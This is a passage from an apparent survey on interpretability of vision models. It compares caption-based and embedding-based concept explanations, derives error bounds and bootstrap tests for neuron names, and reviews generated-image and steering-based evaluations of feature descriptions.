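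The method can find only the biases that cause errors in the available images. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, point out that if every test picture of a waterbird has water in it, a classifier that relies on water makes no mistakes that would reveal the bias. The choice of captioner matters less for the main findings. Kim and colleagues tried five, and all produced "forest", "bamboo" and "beach". But ClipCap was the only one to produce "lake" and the only one to miss "boat", so combining captioners gives a fuller list.

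### Counting words in captions or reading them from the embedding

Generated captions can also supply concept scores for an existing image-text model. *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (2025) introduces EXPLAIN-R, which replaces CLIP's embedding with a weighted sum of concepts, trained to reproduce CLIP's similarities. BLIP-2, a captioning model, writes ten captions for each image, and EXPLAIN-R counts how often each concept occurs in them. The concept vocabulary also comes from generated captions, and for ImageNet it has 18,490 entries after very rare and very common words are removed.

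Peirone and colleagues object that the evidence then comes from BLIP-2 and not from the model under study. Their own method, GRACE, starts with the cosine similarity between CLIP's image embedding and the text embedding $c_j$ of each concept. A small network adjusts these similarities to suppress redundant concepts, and a further step turns them into weights $w_j$ that sum to 1. The rebuilt embedding is

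$$\tilde z = Q\sum_j w_j\,c_j$$

where $Q$ is a learned matrix that turns all the concept vectors together without changing the angles between them. Whereas SpLiCE fits each embedding separately, GRACE trains on many images at once, so that each rebuilt embedding is closest to its own original and any two images stay as similar as they were before.

Peirone and colleagues compared the two sources of evidence by replacing EXPLAIN-R's word counts with the concepts closest to the image in CLIP's embedding space. The table shows accuracy and how often the substitute gave the same answer as CLIP. For Flickr30k and COCO, accuracy is the share of photographs whose own caption ranked first.

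| Dataset | Accuracy, from captions | Accuracy, from embedding | Agreement, from captions | Agreement, from embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50.8% | 52.5% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Flowers-102 | 15.5% | 26.7% | 16.6% | 35.0% |
| Food-101 | 45.9% | 55.7% | 45.8% | 61.0% |
| Flickr30k | 45.7% | 37.8% | 44.5% | 47.1% |
| COCO | 44.2% | 35.2% | 46.7% | 51.3% |

Captions give higher accuracy on the last two datasets, probably because the task there is to find a caption, and BLIP-2 uses the same sort of words as people do in their captions. But an explanation of CLIP should agree with CLIP even when CLIP is wrong, and the embedding agrees with it more often than the captions do on all five datasets. GRACE agrees with CLIP more often than the embedding does on every dataset except ImageNet, where GRACE reaches 60.2%.

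The experiment changes the form of the evidence as well as its source. Caption counts give each concept a frequency, whereas the replacement marks a concept only as present or absent. This difference is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap on ImageNet, since simplifying the numbers should normally lose information.

When EXPLAIN-R was allowed to train on Flickr30k, its substitute found the right caption for 74.5% of photographs, compared with 67.2% for CLIP. To outperform CLIP, the substitute must contain something CLIP lacks, some of which may come from the extra training and some from BLIP-2. If BLIP-2 detects a ladle that has no influence on CLIP's embedding, the explanation may wrongly present the ladle as something CLIP detected.

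Reading concepts from the embedding also has faults. GRACE's strongest concept for ImageNet's rickshaws was "tokyo", and "chile" ranked second for volcanoes. These associations are like "lisbon" for a suspension bridge, though here they do describe what CLIP's embedding is close to. Reading concepts from the embedding also takes much less computing than captioning. For a collection of 3.8 million video clips, captioning eight frames per clip took about 3,000 GPU hours.

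GRACE still uses captions for its word list. With words from captions generated for ImageNet, it classified 32.1% of the Flowers-102 pictures correctly, compared with 25.1% for 15,000 phrases from LAION. On ImageNet itself, the difference was less than one percentage point. The list tailored to ImageNet thus helped most on a dataset it wasn't made for, which suggests that its particular words mattered more than its match to the images.

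### Summarising descriptions into concepts

In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) combine generated descriptions with a sparse autoencoder. They train the autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of the dataset and collect the 20 images that most activate each feature. Llama 3.2 describes each image, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 uses the 20 descriptions to generate ten concepts that might explain the feature. DeepSeek-V3 then rates each concept from 1 to 10 for its relevance to the task, and they keep only those rated above 6. An algorithm selects from the remaining concepts by repeatedly adding the one that most improves the reconstruction of the embeddings. A new linear layer predicts the class from the reconstructed embeddings.

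This design falls between CaBM and an explanation of an existing classifier, because it keeps CLIP's image network unchanged but has a new final layer. Its average accuracy over 11 datasets was 87.0%, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features and 85.7% for LaBo, a bottleneck whose concepts come from a language model that is given no images.

As with SpLiCE at 512 words per image, the small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the words describe the image well. According to the appendix, the search for a suitable number of concepts per image starts at 650, in a space of 768 dimensions. An explanation that shows only the top three therefore omits hundreds of others. For a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, the top concept was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", although the breed isn't striped.

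Gong and colleagues also asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations of correctly classified pictures from five datasets. The volunteers judged whether the concepts were visible, described the picture and had a clear causal link to the class. On average they preferred the new method to LaBo, though LaBo did better on food. LaBo's concepts for a foxglove included "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which no picture can show. Looking at images before writing the concepts seems to keep out such facts.

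### What the captioner leaves out and adds

The food result probably comes from the prompt. Gong and colleagues asked Llama to summarise each dish's appearance and told it, "Do not mention what the food is". They suggest that the model has difficulty describing a dish without naming it, especially when cooking has made the ingredients hard to tell apart. LaBo's language model instead listed ingredients and cooking methods.

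The instruction to avoid "shortcut features such as unrelated background", in the prompt DeepSeek-V3 is given for rating concepts, has a more serious effect. If CLIP's features separate waterbirds from landbirds by the water, "water" will probably get a low rating and disappear from the list. The explanation will then mention beaks and feathers, making the classifier look more sensible than it is. Kim and colleagues found the bamboo because their captioner had no such instruction. CaBM's checklist could cause the same problem if it covers only the parts of a bird.

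Even without a restrictive prompt, captioning models leave things out, partly because they were trained on captions by people, who don't mention everything they see. Choi and Lim measured how well captions reveal concepts that people had labelled in six datasets. A language model read each caption and decided whether it implied the concept. They compared the results with those of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's internal activations, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

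| Kind of concept | BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA-NeXT captions | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Textures | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Backgrounds | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Facial attributes | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Emotions | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Actions | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Choi and Lim blame the loose wording of captions, which often reduce a "dotted pattern" to a "pattern". The comparison favours the autoencoder because the researchers used labelled images to choose its best feature and threshold for each concept, and made no such adjustment for the captions. The two captioners are also older than the Qwen3-VL model in CaBM. The differences between rows still matter, though. Both captioners did poorly on textures, so captions like these are poorly suited to explaining a classifier that relies on texture.

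Erasing phrases from a caption can't reveal the effect of something the caption never mentions, so the explanation will leave it out. If none of the captions of kitchens mention a ladle, CaBM decides without using the ladle, and its explanation correctly omits it. The same omission would be misleading in an explanation of a separate classifier that sees the picture, because that classifier may have used the ladle.

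Captioners can also describe things that aren't there. CaBM's higher temperatures make the wording more varied and probably make these errors more common. Averaging over five captions weakens the effect of a detail that appears in only one, but it doesn't help when all five contain the same error, which is likely if the cause is something the captioner has learned. For example, if a leaf hides a cardinal's head, Qwen3-VL may recognise the bird from its body and write "red crest" because cardinals have one. The phrase helps the text classifier get the right answer, so accuracy rises, and erasing it lowers the score, so it counts as important. The explanation is then correct about what the text classifier used, but it includes a crest that isn't visible in the photograph.

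CUB's attribute labels would let researchers check directly how often the phrases are true of the birds in the photographs. Cagliyan and colleagues compared phrases with individual pictures only in a few hand-tagged examples. In those, CaBM's phrases mostly described visible features, while rival lists included breeding grounds and diet.

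## Testing whether an explanation survives a change of images

When Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced ADE20K with Pascal, the explanation of one neuron changed from "pool table" to "horse". Some such changes are due to chance, because any sample of images contains too many of some things and too few of others. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Yan, Oikarinen and Weng work out how large the effect of chance can be.

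### Naming a neuron as learning in reverse

Training a classifier means searching through possible networks for one whose outputs match the labels people have given. Naming a neuron reverses the search, because the neuron is fixed and the method looks for a concept that matches it. Yan and colleagues treat the neuron as a function $f$ that gives an activation for each image, and a concept as a function $c$ that gives the probability that the concept is present. Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and similar methods then all choose

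$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \hat s(f,c)$$

where $C$ is the vocabulary and $\hat s$ is the similarity between neuron and concept on the probe images. The methods differ in how they measure similarity.

A neuron's name can fit the probe images by chance and fail on new ones, just as a network can with its training images. Suppose only three probe images show a harp, and all three strongly activate a neuron that responds to gilded wood. "Harp" will get an excellent score as a name for that neuron. With 20,000 candidate words, some rare word will probably fit this well by chance.

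### The gap between measured and true similarity

The true similarity $s(f,c)$ is the value the method would find with an unlimited supply of images from the same source as the probe images. The theorem assumes that the vocabulary is finite and that the probe images are independent random draws from that source. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept in the vocabulary satisfies

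$$|\hat s(f,c)-s(f,c)|\le r(\delta/|C|)$$

where $r$ is an error term that depends on the similarity score. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of concepts $|C|$ allows each concept only a small chance of exceeding the limit, so that the chances add up to at most $\delta$. The measured score of the chosen concept could be too high by $r$ and that of the best concept too low by $r$, so the chosen concept is at most $2r$ worse than the best one.

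In the table, $n$ is the number of probe images, $\rho$ is the share of them that contain the concept, and $m$ is the number in which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both. $L$ is $\ln(2|C|/\delta)$.

| Score | Meaning | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of images where neuron and concept are both present or both absent | $\sqrt{L/(2n)}$ |
| AUROC | Chance that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than one without it | $\sqrt{L/(2\rho(1-\rho)n)}$ |
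| Intersection over union | Share of the $m$ images that have both | $\sqrt{L/(2m)}$ |

Take 50,000 images, 20,000 words and 95% confidence. $L$ is $\ln(800{,}000)$, or about 13.6. If one image in 1,000 contains the concept, the AUROC error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{13.6}{2\times0.001\times0.999\times50{,}000}}\approx0.37$$

A concept with a measured AUROC of 0.9 could have a true AUROC of 0.53, which is close to the 0.5 that means the neuron and the concept are unrelated. The same calculation for a more common concept and a shorter list gives the following limits.

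| Images containing the concept | 20,000 words | 1,197 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Removing 94% of the words lowers the limit for the rare concept by only about 11%, because vocabulary size affects the limit only through a logarithm. Making the concept 100 times as common lowers the limit by 90%. Rare concepts are therefore a much bigger problem than a long word list for someone choosing a probe dataset. Getting the error for the rare concept down to 0.05 with 20,000 words would take about 2.7 million images.

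These limits cover the worst case, and actual errors can be much smaller. Each ImageNet class makes up one in 1,000 validation images, the same share as the rare concept in the calculation. When Yan and colleagues matched output neurons to their own classes, the AUROC became accurate much faster than in their artificial data. They suggest this is because training makes these neurons especially good at separating their classes. A hidden neuron rarely matches a concept so well, so its error could be larger.

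A small error term can also be misleading, because it may be larger than the highest score a concept can get. For intersection over union, a neuron active on 2,500 of the 50,000 images has an error limit of about 0.05, but a concept present in only 50 images can't score above 50/2,500, or 0.02, on that neuron.

The theorem also doesn't give a figure for every method. Yan and colleagues found no simple formula for scores like CLIP-Dissect's, so they measured the errors in those scores by experiment. Most errors shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error takes four times as many images. In one example, CLIP-Dissect named a neuron "merchandising" with 100 images, "slogan" with 1,000, and "signage" with both 10,000 and 50,000.

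### A hundred resamples of one dataset

Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method, to test how stable a particular neuron's name is. They create 100 new datasets, each as large as the original, by drawing images from it at random and putting each one back before drawing the next. Each new dataset contains only about 63% of the original's different images, some of them several times. They name the neuron with each dataset, then collect the names, starting with the most frequent, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

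If the runs give "signage" 70 times, "slogan" 20 times, "merchandising" 6 times and "logo" 4 times, the first two names account for 90 runs and the first three for 96, so the set is "signage", "slogan" and "merchandising". This set is much more informative than "signage" alone. Resampling also takes fairly little computation, because the network processes each image only once. The 100 resamples added about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time on one network with Broden's list, but with 20,000 words they took longer than processing the images.

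The table compares the two naming methods on three networks. It gives the average share of runs that produced a neuron's most frequent name, and the average number of names needed to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | Top name, CLIP-Dissect | Top name, Network Dissection | Names needed, CLIP-Dissect | Names needed, Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
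| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.6 | 7.0 |

CLIP-Dissect's top name for a ResNet-50 neuron is thus missing from a third of the runs, even though all the images come from the same dataset. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of each activation. That can't be the whole reason, since Network Dissection is the less stable method on ConvNeXt.

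Stability does not guarantee accuracy, since a method that called every neuron "animal" would be perfectly stable. A method can also appear unstable when only its wording changes, because the procedure counts "sign" and "signage" as different names.

### Whether the set contains the right name

Yan and colleagues also give a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right name. The main text and the appendix print different formulas for it, but the reasoning is short enough to redo. If the right name is missing from the set, at least 95 of the 100 runs must have given a wrong name. If each run is wrong with probability at most $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance of this is at most

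$$\sum_{i=95}^{100}\binom{100}{i}p^i(1-p)^{100-i}$$

For a method that is wrong half the time, this gives a probability of about $6\times10^{-23}$ that the set misses the right name, which is not believable. The calculation wrongly assumes that the resamples are independent. All 100 come from the same images, so if the original dataset happens to favour a wrong name, nearly all the resamples will favour it too.

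If the runs aren't independent, the average number of wrong runs is still at most $100p$, so the chance that 95 or more are wrong is at most $100p/95$, or about $1.05p$. That is no better than the limit for a single run. Resampling therefore shows how much a name depends on which of the dataset's images are included, but it can't replace 100 separately collected datasets.

The guarantee also requires the right name's true similarity to exceed every other name's by some margin $\Delta$. Setting the error term equal to half this margin gives $p$. With AUROC, 50,000 images and 20,000 words, a concept that appears in one image in ten needs a margin of about 0.08 for $p$ to be 0.05. A concept that appears in one image in 1,000 would need a margin of about 0.74, but a perfect score is only 0.5 above the score of an unrelated concept. Near-synonyms are a problem at any frequency, because the margin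 between them is close to zero.

A more basic assumption is that the right concept is in the vocabulary. If a neuron responds to ladles and the vocabulary has "spoon" but not "ladle", all 100 runs may return "spoon". The result would look stable, and more images from the same source wouldn't change it.

The other serious limit is that resampling tests an explanation only on datasets from the same source. The question on the paper's project page is whether the same concept would emerge "with a different dataset", but a resample of Pascal contains only Pascal images. If Pascal has hardly any pool tables, the resamples will have hardly any either, and the neuron may keep the name "horse" in every run.

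Yan and colleagues warn about a neuron in an x-ray classifier that seems to detect cloudy lungs but responds to one hospital's markings instead. If the probe images all come from that hospital and the markings usually accompany cloudy lungs, resampling the images will not reveal the mistake, but adding x-rays from another hospital might.

The bootstrap would be more informative with two datasets. A researcher could run it on ADE20K and Pascal separately and compare the two sets of names. If the sets overlap, chance may explain why the top names differ. If they don't, as when one contains "pool table" and "table" and the other only "horse", the difference probably comes from the datasets.

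### Scores that miss wrong labels

A name can also be stable because the score hardly responds to mistakes. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues test whether a score falls, as it should, when they damage the labels of a correct concept. The missing-label check removes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra-label check adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which imitates a name that is too broad.

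If a neuron is active on exactly the 50 images, out of 50,000, that contain its concept, the three scores change as follows.

| Labels | Accuracy | AUROC | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 of 50 removed | 0.9995 | 0.9998 | 0.50 |
| 50 false ones added | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Accuracy barely changes because almost all the images have neither the concept nor an active neuron. Those images also make accuracy's error term the smallest in the theorem, so accuracy is the easiest score to estimate, but it is one of the least useful for choosing a name. AUROC is sensitive to the false labels but not to the missing ones.

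Oikarinen and colleagues ran both checks on real neurons in eight settings, including language models, and on simulated neurons. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every version. Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. On real neurons, the form of AUROC used in the theorem fell in only 53% of cases when labels were missing.

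They also tested whether each score ranks correct names above incorrect ones for neurons with known concepts. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1. Recall, the score that most human ratings of names are based on, reached 0.67. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, and even a good score needs accurate labels.

### Testing a name on generated images

CoSy, the test that FALCON failed without its selection thresholds, uses generated pictures instead of the original probe images. In their main experiments, Kopf and colleagues generated 50 pictures per name, with a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the name. The first score is the AUROC for using activation to tell these pictures from ordinary photographs. The second is how much higher the average activation is on the generated pictures, in standard deviations.

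Kopf and colleagues used the first score to compare MILAN and CLIP-Dissect with INVERT, which picks the labelled concept whose images the neuron best separates from other images. They tested 50 neurons from a late layer of each network.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
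| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's AUROC is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while INVERT and CLIP-Dissect do much better. INVERT is slightly ahead on most networks, but it also uses AUROC to choose its names. On the second score, CLIP-Dissect is ahead on five of the six networks. MILAN's result partly reflects what an image generator can draw, since MILAN's names include "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing". Vagueness is a fault in an explanation, but "white areas" could be exactly right for some neurons.

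CoSy shows whether a name works on new images, but it can't detect when a name is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of beagles will activate it strongly and "beagle" will get a high score. The ordinary photographs include only a few other dogs, which will hardly lower the score. Both of CoSy's scores fail the missing-label check for this reason.

Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, use a harder comparison. A language model lists concepts closely related to the proposed name, and an image generator makes images of the named concept and the related ones. The test for "golden retriever" would include other breeds, and the name would score about 0.5 for a neuron that responds to all dogs. For a neuron they named "nfl team merchandise", the comparison included tennis merchandise, and the name scored 0.984. The language model can still produce a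 poor comparison. It once listed "rectangles" as an alternative to "lines", although every rectangle contains lines.

Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average CoSy score of 0.95 for LINE, the method that searches for new names with a language model, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. LINE chooses its names by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron, and it uses the same image generator as the test. With a different generator, its score fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

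They therefore also measured the correlation between each neuron's activations on real photographs and SigLIP's scores for the name. LINE again came first, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. The low correlation may be partly due to how they used SigLIP, since an earlier test with the same model gave CLIP-Dissect 0.19. Even so, a name can be nearly perfect at activating a neuron and still predict very little of its activity on ordinary images.

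In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use generated pictures to help name neurons. Their method, SIEVE, proposes several names for a neuron and measures how often pictures of each one produce an activation in the neuron's top 1%. For one neuron, pictures of "small round beards" did so 26% of the time and pictures of "curly dense coat" 98%. On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's names averaged 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect using the same 3,000 words. SIEVE discards names with below-average rates before calculating this average. Without that step, it averaged 73%.

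The generator also has limitations. Ji and colleagues found that SIEVE's rate fell from 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes to 75% for one trained on satellite pictures, while CLIP-Dissect's fell from 57% to 43%. The generated pictures differed from real aerial photographs in perspective and texture, so a correct name could fail because the generator showed the concept from the wrong angle.

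### Descriptions without example images

All these tests start with a name that someone has already chosen, usually by looking at the images that activate a neuron most. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, obtain descriptions without such images. They study vision-language models, in which an image network passes its output to a language model that can answer questions about the picture. A sparse autoencoder first finds features in the image network. They then give the network a plain white image and add one feature's vector $w_i$ to the activations $h$ at every position in a chosen layer:

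$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha w_i$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, which researchers call steering. They ask the language model to describe the picture and use its answer as the description of the feature. Random vectors of the same length gave much worse descriptions, so the answers depend on the feature and aren't just guesses about a white image.

The table shows how well descriptions did in a test like CoSy's, on features from the middle layers of two image networks. In the comparison method, the language model describes the five images that activate a feature most, with the active regions highlighted.

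| Basis of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| White image with steering | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Five most activating images | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Five most activating images with steering | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Steering alone is worse than using example images, but it can avoid describing incidental objects in those images. The model described one feature as a bird on a branch among blossoms when given the feature's example images, but as thin, tangled branches with small, dark berries when steering was used. The bird may have been in the images only because birds sit on branches. Pool tables and horses similarly depend on which dataset supplies the images.

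Ferrando and colleagues looked for this mistake in the 300 features where the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. In each network, the model given highlighted example images described an animal for 125 features that steering had linked to the background. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced this to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3. Steering has a count of zero only because its descriptions were used to decide which features belonged to the background. Combining steering with highlighted images gave the best overall scores but only reduced the mistakes to 116 and 117.

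Steering can also be used to check other descriptions. The more closely a description from example images agreed with the one from steering, the better it generally did in the tests with generated pictures. Agreement is informative because the model describes a white image during steering, so a misleading set of example images can't directly affect that description.

The method still depends on other datasets. The autoencoder learned its features from ImageNet, and the language model can describe only what it learned to put into words during training. Larger language models gave better descriptions of the same features, so a description may be poor because of the language model that wrote it. Steering also needs an image network already connected to a language model, which an ordinary ResNet classifier isn't.
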